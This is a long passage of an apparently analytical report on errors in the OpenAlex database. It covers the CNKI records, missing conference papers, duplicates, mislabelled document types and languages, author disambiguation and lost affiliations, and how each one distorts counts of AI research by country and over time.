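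The other possible explanation was that OpenAlex had lost some of its sources. Of the journals with papers in 2011, 4,506 had none in 2016, and those journals had supplied about 41% of China's papers in 2011. About 92% of the lost papers had come from the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest bibliographic database. Zheng and colleagues also examined the 50 journals with the steepest decline among those still present in 2016. Their combined total fell from 55,536 papers to 114, and OpenAlex had taken the articles of 49 of them from CNKI.

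From 2003 to 2011, CNKI supplied 60% to 70% of China's papers in OpenAlex. Its share fell to 35% in 2014 and 1.6% in 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed every CNKI record, the bump disappeared, which is much stronger evidence than the check on 50 institutions. CNKI tightened access for users outside China, which may have stopped the supply by blocking the programs that collected records for OpenAlex or for Microsoft before it, but Zheng and colleagues call the evidence for this circumstantial.

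Most of the CNKI papers that OpenAlex labels as English do not belong in a count of English-language research. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 of them from each of seven years between 2000 and 2016 and report that 99% were in Chinese, compared with 5% of about 900 papers from other sources. OpenAlex determines a paper's language from its title and abstract, which Chinese journals often supply in English.

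The CNKI records make China's output appear to fall by a third in five years, from about 548,000 papers in 2011 to roughly 360,000 in 2016. Without them, it rises from between 165,000 and 220,000 papers to about 355,000, an increase of at least 60%. The 548,000 comes from dividing the 55,536 papers by their published share of China's 2011 total, 10.13%, and the 360,000 comes from the same calculation for 2016.

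The CNKI records also distort long-term comparisons with the United States. OpenAlex shows the two countries level in 2011, but without those records China would have had only 30% to 40% of the American total. A reader who trusted the chart would conclude that China caught up in 2011, fell back for five years and then caught up again. A chart that starts in 2011 or 2012 begins near the top of the bump, which makes China's later growth look too slow.

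From 2016 on, the OpenAlex series for China is almost identical to those from Scopus and Web of Science, so this fault does not undermine comparisons that begin in 2016 or later. However, Zheng and colleagues also report that OpenAlex held fewer Chinese papers than Web of Science from 2016 to 2020. For earlier years, they suggest excluding works with ".cnki." in their web address.

Whether to exclude the CNKI papers depends on what the analyst wants to count. They are real research, and an analyst counting everything Chinese scientists publish would want them. But OpenAlex was never a good source for that total. Zheng and colleagues compared its CNKI holdings for Tsinghua University and Peking University with CNKI's own, and found that OpenAlex held a low and erratic share even before 2016.

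They did not separate out AI papers, so the size of the bump in AI is unknown. It could be smaller than in science as a whole, because CNKI supplied journal articles and AI researchers publish heavily at conferences. Filtering for English, as the AI Index does, doesn't remove the mislabeled papers, because their English abstracts cause the language detector to classify them as English. Those abstracts also give an AI classifier enough text to work on.

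### Wider coverage than the paid databases

Scopus also has gaps, so an analyst who goes back to it because of the CNKI problem will still miss papers. Alonso-Alvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, found that OpenAlex covered African publications more extensively than Scopus or Web of Science. Its records were less complete, particularly for affiliations, references and funders, but an analyst can add missing details to an existing record.

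About 75% of the works in OpenAlex are in English, compared with 95% in Web of Science, according to a study by Céspedes and colleagues. Web of Science and Scopus both favour established journals, mostly in English, so a smooth curve in either database shows steady growth in only a selected part of China's output and leaves out most of what CNKI holds.

Broad coverage does not always bring the instability seen in China. Zheng and colleagues checked samples of papers labelled as English from France, South Korea and Indonesia. France and South Korea, like China, have national databases that feed into OpenAlex, yet few of their sampled papers were not in English. The share was much higher for Indonesia. Indonesia ranks among the ten most productive countries in OpenAlex but not in other databases, so part of its lead in "English-language" papers probably comes from mislabelling.

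Improvements in coverage can cause breaks too. In early 2026, OpenAlex added about 4.6 million records from Japanese repositories, so Japan's total will be higher in a 2026 snapshot than in a 2025 one for reasons that have little to do with Japanese research. An analyst can avoid this by taking every year of a series from the same snapshot, but that would not have removed the CNKI bump, which lies within a single snapshot.

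### Conference papers without a DOI

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, many of which do not register DOIs. In November 2022, DBLP, a largely hand-curated bibliography of computer science, listed about 320,000 open-access conference publications. *BIP! NDR (NoDoiRefs)* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 260,000 of them, or 81%, had no DOI. The proportion among all conference papers must be lower, since IEEE and other large publishers register DOIs for the proceedings they sell.

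The open-access group matters a great deal for AI because it includes three of the leading machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS and ICML have traditionally posted their papers on free websites without DOIs, and ICLR uses OpenReview, a site that hosts submissions alongside their reviews. No published study appears to have measured what share of these conferences' papers OpenAlex holds, which is surprising given how often reports on AI rely on it.

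Many of the authors also post their papers on arXiv, so OpenAlex probably holds a lot of them as preprints. Those papers would still count towards a country's total but would be missing from a ranking based on papers at top conferences, which makes the ranking the riskier use of the data.

The gap may also have grown. Koloveas and colleagues note that Microsoft Academic Graph partly covered papers without DOIs until it closed in December 2021. If nothing fully replaced it, OpenAlex would hold a smaller share of conference papers from 2022 on, and AI research at conferences would seem to grow more slowly than it did.

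Even the conference papers that OpenAlex holds are hard to count consistently. *Walden* found that the number of works whose source was labelled a conference fell by 42% between the two snapshots, from 1.33 million to 0.77 million. The papers may well still be in the database under another source type. A few months later, a change to document types raised the number of conference papers from 2.8 million to 18.2 million. The source label and the document type are separate fields, so an analyst could report a sharp fall or a sharp rise in conference papers depending on which they used.

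### Preprints and duplicates

The evidence on arXiv is better but contradictory. In November 2025, Miura (2025) reported on OpenAlex's user forum that the database was missing about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers, 37% of those in quantitative biology and 74% of those in astrophysics. Most of the missing papers dated from 2007 to 2021. Miura suspected this was because arXiv only began adopting DOIs around 2022.

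Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, found much higher coverage. They matched 97.4% of 2.6 million arXiv preprints to OpenAlex by DOI, and at least 98% of preprints on five smaller servers. They do not explain the difference or give the year of their snapshot. OpenAlex may have filled the gap in the meantime, or the two calculations may have used different matching methods.

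The correct figure matters because the reported gap is mainly in the earlier years. If OpenAlex held 60% of arXiv's computer science papers from 2015 and all of them from 2023, its counts would overstate growth between those years by two-thirds. A count that included journal and conference versions would be less distorted, since many of the missing preprints have a published version in the index.

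The opposite risk is that OpenAlex fails to match a preprint with its published version and counts one paper twice. Henrique (2024), in *Help*, a thread on the same forum, points out that Crossref treats a preprint and the resulting article as separate objects, each with its own DOI. OpenAlex often has no explicit link to match them by.

Miura and Sakata show how often such links are missing. According to the preprint servers' own metadata, 46.5% of arXiv preprints had appeared in a journal. They then searched for journal articles with the same first author and a similar title. Across the six servers, this added 556,639 published preprints, about 29% of the final total of 1.9 million. Their title rule was fairly loose. Two ten-word titles would match with only four words in common, so some pairs are probably different papers by the same person.

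Nobody appears to have measured how many AI papers OpenAlex counts twice, but the duplicates could noticeably inflate a headline figure. Repositories held about a quarter of the AI publications that Stanford HAI counted for 2024. If a fifth of those repository papers also had a separate record as a published paper, the total would be about 5% too high. The error would inflate the counts most for countries whose researchers post the most preprints, and it would exaggerate growth if posting preprints became more common.

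Other kinds of duplicate matter less. Crossref's *Double trouble with DOIs* reports that 0.8% of about 524,000 DOIs had an unmarked duplicate, usually because the same publisher had registered the item twice. OpenAlex also found thousands of journals with more than one record, often under a translated or former name. It merged 27,728 of these extra records, which corrected the journal details of more than six million works. Splitting a journal across records makes it look smaller, but it doesn't change a country's total number of papers unless the analyst selects papers by journal.

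### Editorials counted as articles

Most reports count only certain document types, such as articles and reviews, because editorials and tables of contents are not research. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compared document type labels for 6.6 million records from 2021 to 2023 that were in both OpenAlex and Web of Science. OpenAlex labelled 303,582 of them as articles or reviews when Web of Science did not, while the reverse happened for only 8,998.

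They checked 645 of the larger group by hand, and OpenAlex was wrong in 93.5% of cases. Most were editorials, book reviews or letters. If that rate holds for the whole group, about 4.5% of the items OpenAlex labelled as articles or reviews in the shared set were something else. Their comparison leaves out meeting abstracts, and counting those as errors would raise the figure to about 6%.

The problem is worse outside the shared set. *Presenting a classifier to detect research contributions in OpenAlex* (Haupka, 2025) describes a program trained to recognize non-research items from features such as the number of pages, authors and references. The program flagged 10.75% of the 42.7 million items that OpenAlex listed as journal articles or reviews from 2014 to 2023, but only 1.5% of those that Scopus also called articles or reviews.

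Haupka then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged items by hand. He could open 90 of the flagged items, of which 69 were non-research, and 84 of the unflagged ones, of which 9 were non-research. Correcting the 10.75% for both kinds of mistake gives a non-research share of about 18%, although with so few papers checked it could easily be 12% or 24%. Several of the research papers the program wrongly flagged came from Malaysian, Indonesian or Russian sources with little metadata. Using the program to clean the data could therefore remove research papers from those countries.

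The error rate also depends heavily on the subject. Doğan and Sezen (2026), in *OpenAlex in focus*, hand-checked 6,640 records about open peer review and disagreed with OpenAlex's document type for 43% of them. AI is probably much less affected, since Haupka's program flagged fewer items in the physical sciences, which include computer science, than in health and social science. A count of AI papers in medicine would need more care.

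The rebuild that Mantena announced in July 2026 replaced these labels throughout the database. OpenAlex had mostly copied each work's type from its source, and "article" had become the default for anything unclear. The new system checks about 160 rules in order and applies the first that fits. For example, a title that starts with "Erratum to:" marks the work as a correction. The first run changed the labels of 49.6 million works, about a tenth of the database. The number of articles fell from 264.5 million to 240.3 million, and reviews fell by 76%.

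OpenAlex tested its new type labels by having three language models label 1,000 works without seeing the old or new type. The old labels matched the models' majority label 69.3% of the time, and the new ones matched 78.1% of the time. By that test, more than a fifth of the new labels are still wrong. About a quarter of all works come with no type, and OpenAlex still labels them articles if no rule fits.

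For AI, the biggest consequence is that a filter for articles now misses many conference papers that it found in early 2026, when they were still labeled "article". If an analyst kept last year's figures and added only the newest year from the new snapshot, the drop would look like a decline in AI research.

### Languages and years

Language errors, like errors in document type, are rare among papers that the paid databases also hold and more common elsewhere. Of the 5.9 million articles and reviews in Mongeon and colleagues' shared set, OpenAlex labelled 12,445 (about 0.2%) as English when Web of Science did not. OpenAlex was wrong in 94% of the 330 they checked. Across OpenAlex more widely, Céspedes and colleagues found that about 7% of articles were mislabelled as English.

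OpenAlex's language labels are especially unreliable for Chinese papers. Web of Science labelled 3,915 of the shared articles as Chinese, while OpenAlex labelled only 394. Both counts are small because the set is mostly English journals, but they suggest that the English filter still lets in most Chinese-language papers, even from years long after the CNKI records stopped. Language errors also affect preprints, and in spring 2026 OpenAlex listed language detection on arXiv among the bugs it planned to fix.

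OpenAlex and Web of Science differ more often on publication year than on language. Mongeon and colleagues found different years for 8.1% of the shared articles, and in more than four-fifths of those cases OpenAlex's was one year earlier. Usually both years were correct, because OpenAlex had recorded when the article first appeared online and Web of Science had recorded the year of the journal issue, though neither did so consistently. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) also found differences in year between OpenAlex and Scopus, and its spot checks of published articles found errors in both databases.

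Dates that are a year early have little effect on growth. Suppose a field grows by 20% a year and the database dates 7% of each year's papers a year early. Each year loses 7% of its own papers and gains 7% of the next year's, of which there are 20% more, so every count rises by 1.4% and the growth rate stays at 20%. The error would matter if the share of early dates changed, or if an analyst wanted to know whether a surge began before or after an event such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

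### Missing references

Some maps of AI research use citations instead of subject labels. They link papers that cite one another, or that cite the same earlier work, and treat each dense cluster as a research area. A paper with no references in the database can appear on such a map only if other papers cite it. Otherwise it is missing from the map even though the database holds it.

Borrego and Urbano found that 64% of works in OpenAlex's standard version, about 173.5 million, had no references. Many of those works are datasets, front matter or other items that cite little, so the figure overstates how often references are missing. But OpenAlex also drops references from ordinary papers, because it stores only those it can link to another work in the index. Borrego and Urbano show an article for which OpenAlex kept five of nine references, though at least one of the four missing works was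 in the index.

The losses are modest for recent papers in established journals. Culbert and colleagues compared 16.8 million publications that OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science all held, and found that OpenAlex's coverage of references was comparable to that of the other two. OpenAlex had 586 million references for these papers and the others had about 725 million each, but Scopus and Web of Science also store references to works they do not index. A citation map cannot use those references, so the gap in usable links is smaller than the gap in totals.

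The losses are much heavier for less prestigious research. Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026), in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, found that OpenAlex listed no references for 57% of Global South articles that were below the median for both institutional prestige and journal impact. Their regression linked the disparities mainly to journal and institutional prestige, which suggests that a country affects missingness mostly through where its researchers work and publish.

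Missing references can distort measures of how far AI has spread, such as Tan and colleagues' count of papers in other sciences that cite AI work. Suppose 20% of papers in each of two groups of countries cite AI work, but the index lacks all references for 10% of the richer group's papers and 57% of the poorer group's. The measured shares would be 18% and 8.6%, and AI would seem to have spread about twice as far in the richer countries. Leaving out papers with no indexed references would remove most of this false gap if the remaining papers were typical.

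Better data can also create a false increase. *Walden* reports that the number of references OpenAlex holds for IEEE's journal articles from 2018 to 2024 rose by 15% between the two snapshots, while the number for Elsevier's grew by 16.5 million. OpenAlex attributes the gains to better detection of references in documents. Anyone who used citations to measure AI's influence in September 2025 and again in February 2026 would have found an increase even if they had looked at the same papers both times.

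## Deciding who wrote a paper

Author disambiguation is the step of deciding which papers carrying the same or similar names belong to one person. Counts of AI researchers depend on it, as do measures of how much they publish, how long they stay in the field and whether they move abroad. A national paper count can be correct even if nobody knows which people wrote the papers.

### How OpenAlex builds a profile

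OpenAlex treats each name on each paper as a separate authorship. A machine-learning model uses the six signals described earlier (name, co-authors, institution, topic, citations and ORCID) to predict whether two authorships belong to the same person. Software then groups the matching authorships into a profile with its own ID. In OpenAlex's own example, the names J. Schmidt and John Jacob Jingleheimer Schmidt both appear on papers about the history of ketchup-making from the same university, so the software should group them together. It should leave out a J.J.J. Schmidt who studies weasel migration.

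The signals differ a lot in strength. OpenAlex evaluated its system on a reference set of 1,400 authors and found that the rarity of a name matters most. A matching surname and first initial is good evidence for a rare name but almost worthless for a common one like J. Smith. About 17% of the false merges OpenAlex analysed came from initials, as when the software wrongly credits a paper by "D. Sutcliffe" to David L. Sutcliffe. Three or more shared co-authors are strong evidence, but one or two are much weaker. A matching ORCID is close to proof, but publishers supply one for only about 30% of recent works.

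OpenAlex gives a single placeholder ID to every authorship whose name is missing, too short to use or a phrase such as "Unknown Author". If an analyst forgets to remove that ID, it will probably rank as the world's most prolific researcher. In July 2023, OpenAlex also introduced a better clustering model and gave every author a new ID. Anyone who tracked researchers by ID across that date would wrongly conclude that all of them had left and been replaced by new ones.

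### ORCID errors and repairs

Researchers can maintain lists of their own papers on ORCID, which should make disambiguation easy. In 2024, OpenAlex imported these lists, adding 900,000 ORCIDs and linking 56 million more authorships to an ORCID. That October, Priem (2024) reported in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* that the import had also introduced two new kinds of error. Some ORCID lists contain typos or other people's papers, and OpenAlex had copied these mistakes. The lists also don't show which name on each paper is the researcher's, so the software still had to match names and sometimes chose the wrong co-author.

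Priem described both errors as relatively rare but warned that they cascade. If the software assigns a paper to the wrong co-author, the right one loses it, and the software then uses the faulty profile as evidence when assigning other papers. In spring 2026, OpenAlex estimated that ORCID data are right about 95% of the time and acknowledged that older versions of its software had treated them as always correct. If 5% of the 56 million links were wrong, there would be 2.8 million errors before any of them caused others.

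Repairs have taken longer than planned. Priem expected a fix in January 2025. In January 2026, OpenAlex promised a complete rewrite of author disambiguation by the end of March, but it had not finished by the spring. It had split about 3.2 million wrongly merged profiles by looking for conflicting ORCIDs within a profile. This method can find a merge only if at least two of the people have ORCIDs on their papers, so it probably missed many.

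Users were still finding merged profiles that May. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026) describes a paper by Miaosen Pang, who works on metal alloys. OpenAlex's snapshot listed the author as "Marion Pang", with the ORCID of a proteomics researcher. Another user found that Thaynara Silva de Oliveira and Tatiana Silva de Oliveira shared an ID. These complaints show that the software sometimes merges people whose names plainly differ, though not how often. OpenAlex explained that its algorithm had given other signals more weight than the name, and planned to fix such cases with a new program for reading names.

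Anyone who wants to correct a profile has to correct its list of works. OpenAlex recommends searching for variants of the name as printed on papers, then checking which results are missing from the profile. Jason Priem's profile listed 67 works, but a search for four forms of his name returned 110. Adding "J. Priem" to the search would also return papers by Richard J. Priem, a different person. Looking for printed names that do not fit can also reveal works that do not belong on the profile, although it would flag correctly listed papers if a researcher had married and changed surname. Most of the missing works are on "splinter" profiles with one or two papers each.

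Checking profiles by hand is practical for a few hundred researchers but not for everyone in AI. For larger studies, an analyst can repeat the analysis with a second set of profiles. *New data release of OAL curations stemming from the OpenBIB project* (bibliometrie.info, 2026) describes one that Jack Culbert of the German research institute GESIS developed for OpenAlex's July 2025 data. A finding that holds with both sets is less likely to result from one program's mistakes, though both programs start from much the same names and affiliations.

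### Pairwise precision and recall

Researchers usually measure the two disambiguation mistakes, merging and splitting, by looking at pairs of papers:

$$\text{pairwise precision} = \frac{\text{pairs correctly placed together}}{\text{all pairs placed together}}$$

$$\text{pairwise recall} = \frac{\text{pairs correctly placed together}}{\text{all pairs that belong together}}$$

Suppose two researchers are both called Wei Zhang. The first publishes three papers in Wuhan from 2010 to 2012, with 12, 7 and 3 citations, then moves to Singapore and publishes three more from 2014 to 2016, with 9, 5 and 1. The second publishes four papers in Toronto from 2018 to 2023, with 10, 8, 6 and 2 citations. The first researcher's six papers form 15 pairs and the second's four form 6, so 21 pairs of papers have the same author.

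If the software merges the two researchers, it groups all ten papers together, which makes 45 pairs. These include all 21 correct pairs, so recall is 100%, but precision is 21 out of 45, or 47%. If the software instead splits the first Wei Zhang's papers at the move to Singapore, it produces profiles with three, three and four papers. These contain 12 pairs, all correct, so precision is 100% and recall is 12 out of 21, or 57%.

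The two mistakes bias the usual statistics about researchers in opposite directions. The h-index in the table is the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

| | Correct profiles | Merged | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Papers per researcher | 5 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Average h-index | 3.5 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Average career span in years | 5.5 | 13 | 3 |
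| International moves | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If a database merges different researchers into one profile about as often as it splits one researcher across several, the errors can cancel out in the total number of researchers. They still distort a list of the most productive researchers, because merged profiles rise to the top and split ones drop off.

Splitting especially harms studies of migration. Researchers who change country usually get a new institution and new co-authors, two of the signals the software uses to group papers into one profile. It is therefore more likely to split the profiles of researchers who move than of those who stay. Merging adds moves that never happened, and these can be more common in one direction. If the older of two namesakes worked in the United States and the younger works in China, the merged profile looks like a return to China. Since AI research in China has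 grown so quickly, this error could well be more common than the reverse.

A high pairwise score does not guarantee an accurate count of researchers. An author with 100 papers accounts for 4,950 pairs. If two of those papers each end up on a separate splinter profile, the other 98 still form 4,753 pairs, so recall is 96%, but the database now lists three researchers instead of one. OpenAlex's splinter profiles are errors of this kind, and they hardly affect pairwise recall.

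### How often profiles are wrong

The check most relevant to AI is also the smallest. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) looked up arXiv computer science authors in OpenAlex. One of them then checked 20 random authors by hand and found errors in nine. By comparison, two of 20 papers had topic errors. Most of the nine authors were junior researchers with ambiguous names whom OpenAlex had merged with more senior ones. With only 20 authors checked, the true error rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, but even a quarter is high. The check may also predate some of OpenAlex's repairs in early 2026.

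Elazar and Antoniak wanted to know whether junior researchers were more likely to post papers with AI-generated abstracts. A detection program flagged 11% of abstracts for authors with an h-index of 5 or less and 7% for those above 30. Merging probably shrinks this gap rather than creating it. If 30% of the apparently senior authors were really juniors, with the same 11% rate, the rate for actual seniors would be about 5.3%, and the gap would be almost six percentage points instead of four. Elazar and Antoniak still put the result in an appendix with a strong warning, which seems right given the audit.

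Zhao and Chen (2025) ran a much larger test in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*. They chose 900 researchers each from China, the United States and Europe who were corresponding authors in highly ranked journals between 2019 and 2023. They used email addresses, institutions and a language model with web search to work out which papers each person had written. They then looked up the researchers' IDs in OpenAlex and in the system run by Clarivate, which owns Web of Science.

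| Researchers out of 900 | OpenAlex | Clarivate |
|---|---|---|
| China, more than one ID | 87 | 147 |
| China, no ID | 72 | 30 |
| United States, more than one ID | 54 | 104 |
| United States, no ID | 108 | 14 |

By this measure, OpenAlex split fewer researchers than its paid competitor but left more of them unidentified. Both systems split more researchers in China than in the United States. Zhao and Chen also found that OpenAlex's recall was above 90% in information and electronics, the closest of their three fields to AI, but they described its precision as "not high" in any region. This suggests that merging is the bigger problem in computing, which agrees with the arXiv audit.

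The sample makes the comparison between countries hard to interpret. Zhao and Chen drew first on names linked to two or three email addresses, which are the difficult cases, and added easier ones where they ran short. The difficult cases provided 523 authors from China but only 241 from the United States, so the Chinese sample was harder. They also excluded every name with more than three addresses. This removed the most common names, where merging is likely to be worst, so the results may overstate how well both systems perform. Their measure of precision has a separate weakness, because it counts a paper missing from their own reference list as a database error even if the database is right.

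Clarivate's precision was lower when calculated on everyone's pooled papers than when averaged across individual researchers. A few very large merged profiles would produce that difference, since each counts as only one researcher in the average but adds many wrong papers to the pool. A study that reports figures for the typical researcher is therefore safer than one that adds up papers or citations across profiles.

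Duplicate papers inflate researchers' output even if their profiles are otherwise correct. Zhao and Chen found that OpenAlex returned at least one title more than once for 391 of the 900 American researchers and 176 of the Chinese ones. In the worst case, eight of 23 papers were duplicates.

### Careers that start at the top

Another way to find errors is to look for implausible careers. In biomedicine, the last author on a paper is usually the head of the laboratory, a position that takes years to reach. In *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, Zhou and Sun (2024) examined 5.8 million biomedical authors in OpenAlex who first published after 1999 and had been last author at least once. About 62% of them were last author on a paper in their first year of publishing.

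Splitting would explain this. If OpenAlex puts one paper by an established professor in a separate profile, that profile looks like a new researcher starting in a senior position. The pattern was also more common where disambiguation is harder. Among authors who became last author within five years, the rate was over 80% for those without affiliation data and about 60% for those with it. It was over 70% for those without an ORCID and about 40% for those with one.

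However, the 62% is not the share of profiles that are wrong. The rate was about 40% even among authors with an ORCID, and it seems unlikely that so many of their profiles are splinters. Some papers probably do not put the head of the laboratory last, as Zhou and Sun acknowledge. They also included only people who had been last author at some point, which excluded many junior scientists who would have lowered the rate. The differences between groups are better evidence than the rate itself, although researchers who register an ORCID may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

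This test can find one person's record split into several, but it misses most cases where different people's records are merged, which was the main kind of error in the arXiv audit. If the software joins a student to a professor with the same name, the combined career starts earlier than the student's and looks normal.

The false debuts distort studies of how many people enter a field, because an analyst who counts first papers in AI would include every splinter as a newcomer. Zhou and Sun also found that, before about 2008, women had the impossible career pattern slightly more often than men. Older comparisons of men's and women's careers may therefore partly reflect differences in the quality of their records.

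### Why Chinese names are harder

Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, gives many different names the same spelling. The surnames 张 and 章 both become Zhang, and the given names 伟, 薇 and 巍 all become Wei. They combine into six different names in Chinese, but an English-language paper prints all six as Wei Zhang. Two-character names, which have a single-syllable given name like Wei, are especially likely to share a spelling.

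After Zhao and Chen compared emails and institutions, 69% of the cases that were still ambiguous involved Chinese authors. One name, Zhiguo Zhang, appeared with three unrelated sets of institutions and probably belonged to three people. OpenAlex also warns that false matches are more common for East Asian names and recommends relying more on ORCID, institutions and co-authors.

AI research is unusually exposed to this problem. Authors in China appear on more than a third of AI papers, and many researchers elsewhere also have Chinese names. Topics and citations are also weaker signals within the field. They can easily separate a Wei Zhang in computer vision from a surgeon with the same name, but they are much less useful for separating two Wei Zhangs who both work on image recognition and cite the same famous papers.

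Suppose China has 100,000 AI researchers and the United States has 50,000, and merging hides 20% of the Chinese researchers but only 5% of the Americans. The database would then show 80,000 and 47,500, so China's lead would shrink from 2 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. Output per researcher would look 25% too high in China and 5% too high in the United States. Splitting has the opposite effect and may also be more common for Chinese names, so the headcounts could be closer to the truth than the productivity figures. Nobody seems to have measured both errors on the same large sample of AI researchers. Doing so would also help forecasters who use the number of researchers as an input.

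### Do these errors change results about AI?

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, argue that author errors have little effect on their results. They compared five AI subfields using 106,622 papers from leading conferences, taking author data from OpenAlex. They cite one bad profile, "Xiaohong Chen", with an h-index of 254 and 19,030 publications, which would be more than one paper a day over a 40-year career. But they point out that such profiles are rare, since more than 88% of their 111,329 authors have an h-index of 29 or less and only 0.31% are above 100.

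They are right about most of the study, since eight of their twelve measures, including citations, authors per paper and collaboration with industry, do not use author profiles. Their median h-index for each subfield is also fairly robust to a few extreme profiles.

Extreme profiles are rare, but that does not show that merging is rare. In the earlier example, merging two researchers with h-indexes of 4 and 3 gave a profile with an h-index of 6, which would not stand out. A high h-index can also be real, so 0.31% is not an estimate of the error rate, which could be higher or lower.

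The reply is weakest for the three measures that use only the most productive authors in each subfield, because merging makes authors look more productive. Suppose a subfield has 22,000 profiles and 2% of them, or 440, are merged. If half of those have enough papers to reach the top 1,000, merged profiles make up 22% of that group, compared with only 2% of all profiles.

One of these measures is how often two collaborators of the same top-1,000 author also work with each other. Li and colleagues found that this fell in all five subfields from 2000–2004 to 2020–2024, and concluded that AI researchers had moved from closed teams to more open collaboration. A merged profile usually lowers this measure because it connects two groups of collaborators who have never worked with each other. If merging became more common as the number of Chinese authors grew, it would produce some of the decline.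 Li and colleagues can't rule that out from the share of authors with very high h-indexes.

They also found that the top 3,000 authors in most subfields increasingly kept the same collaborators from one period to the next. Merging could affect this result in either direction. If an author works with one Wei Zhang and later with another, a merged profile counts the two as the same person, so collaboration seems more stable. But if two merged researchers were active in different periods, they look like one author who replaced all their collaborators.

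The results on changes of subject are probably the most vulnerable, because Li and colleagues used the complete publication records of the top 3,000 authors. They list molecular biology and statistical physics among the fields that supply researchers to AI. Some scientists do make that move, but if an index merged a biologist's record with that of a younger AI researcher of the same name, the result would look exactly the same. Checking a few dozen of these apparent moves by hand would show how many are real.

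### The 89% fall in moves to the United States

The best-known recent figure on the movement of AI researchers comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, including 80% in the last year. The data come from Zeki, which ThePrint (2026) describes as a talent analytics firm, and not from OpenAlex's author profiles. Zeki identifies people from observable work such as research papers, data repositories and new AI models. It also has to link that work to individuals, but the error rates measured for OpenAlex don't show how accurately Zeki does this.

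Zeki identifies talent only outside China, which limits the finding more clearly than any doubt about names. A researcher who moves from Beijing to Boston may appear in the data as new American talent rather than as a migrant. The 89% figure therefore may not reflect migration from China, which has one of the world's largest AI workforces.

It is also not entirely clear what fell by 89%. The wording suggests arrivals, but the report's section on mobility measures net flow, or arrivals minus departures. American net flow fell 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. In a later chapter, Stanford HAI notes that cross-border inflows and outflows are both declining. If that holds for the United States, net flow fell because arrivals dropped more than departures did, not because more people left.

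The net flow figures are 12-month rolling averages. If they average monthly counts, as the published decimals suggest, the net gain was about 3,900 people a year at the peak and about 310 in 2025. Zeki counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States that year, so the steep fall has had little effect on the total so far.

The most recent part of the decline may also be overstated. Someone who moves in the autumn might not publish anything from the new address until the following year. If Zeki detects moves from the addresses on publications, its 2025 figure will rise as more work appears. Comparing the 2024 figure in two successive releases of Zeki's data would show how large this delay is.

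## Finding a paper's institution and country

To count papers by country, databases use the affiliation listed beside each author's name to identify where the author worked. An affiliation may be missing from the database, or the software may fail to recognize the institution or pick the wrong one. Missing affiliations have distorted recent figures on AI the most.

### Reading an affiliation line

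ROR, the registry that supplies OpenAlex's list of institutions, has its own program for matching affiliations to institutions. ROR's *Announcing a new affiliation matching strategy* (2025) explains that the first version, from 2019, split a long affiliation into pieces and ran several searches of the registry. It found no match for "Department of Cognitive Sciences, School of Social Sciences, University of California, Irvine, California", perhaps because the university's name contains a comma. The newer version runs a single search for the most likely institution and matches this affiliation correctly. Its designers mainly wanted fewer false matches, because nobody checks each result when a program processes millions of affiliations.

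ROR's *Default affiliation matching strategy is now single search* (2026) reports that the newer strategy has higher precision and recall than the old one. The newer strategy can still do worse on a particular affiliation line.

OpenAlex has changed its own matching several times. ROR's *OpenAlex case study* (2023) describes an early model that OpenAlex trained partly on artificial affiliation lines, which it built from registry entries to make the model more robust. OpenAlex switched to ROR's single search in 2025 and updated its matching again in August and September 2026. Such changes can affect papers that are years old. In the forum thread *changing counts of papers linked to institutions*, a user ran the same script before and after the Walden release and got different totals for papers published in 2020, even for big institutions and well-known journals.

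OpenAlex reports that it matches papers to most academic institutions with precision above 98% and recall above 90%. At exactly those values, an institution's count would be about 8% too low (0.90 / 0.98 ≈ 0.92). A country's count should be more accurate, because a wrong match is often to another institution in the same country. In spring 2026, OpenAlex listed institutions with no country code among the faults it planned to fix, so even a correct match may not identify a country.

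### The affiliations that went missing

In December 2025, Najko Jahn of SUB Göttingen, a German university library, measured how many journal articles in OpenAlex had an institution listed. He checked about 13.5 million articles, published between 2018 and 2025 by 25 publishers, in both a September 2025 snapshot and one from after the Walden release.

| Articles with an institution | Published in 2023 | Published in 2025 |
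|---|---|---|
| September 2025 snapshot | 95% | 61% |
| Walden snapshot | 84% | 54% |

In both OpenAlex snapshots, newer articles were less likely to have an institution. The Walden release also lost institutions for older articles that had one in September. Across all years, 1.28 million fewer articles had an institution after the release. The authors' names remained, so counting papers or authors would not have revealed the loss.

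These percentages probably make the data look more complete than they were. Jahn counted an article as covered if at least one of its authors had an institution listed. A paper with ten authors and nine missing affiliations therefore counted as covered, although a country could easily be missing from its record.

The losses varied widely by publisher. Only 6.3% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had an institution in the Walden snapshot, compared with 94% of its 2023 articles in the September snapshot. The number of Wiley articles with an institution hardly changed between the snapshots. Springer Nature had fewer such articles for 2024 after the release but more for 2025.

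Part of the explanation is that Wiley sends affiliations to Crossref, while Elsevier and Springer Nature do not. But OpenAlex used to have affiliations for nearly all of Elsevier's articles. Porter explains in *No shortcuts to research information citizenship* that OpenAlex had been collecting them from publishers' web pages. Publishers then began blocking automated access, mostly because AI companies' crawlers were overloading their websites. The blocks also stopped OpenAlex, so the AI boom seems to have damaged one of the main sources of data about AI research. Problems with OpenAlex's new code added to the losses.

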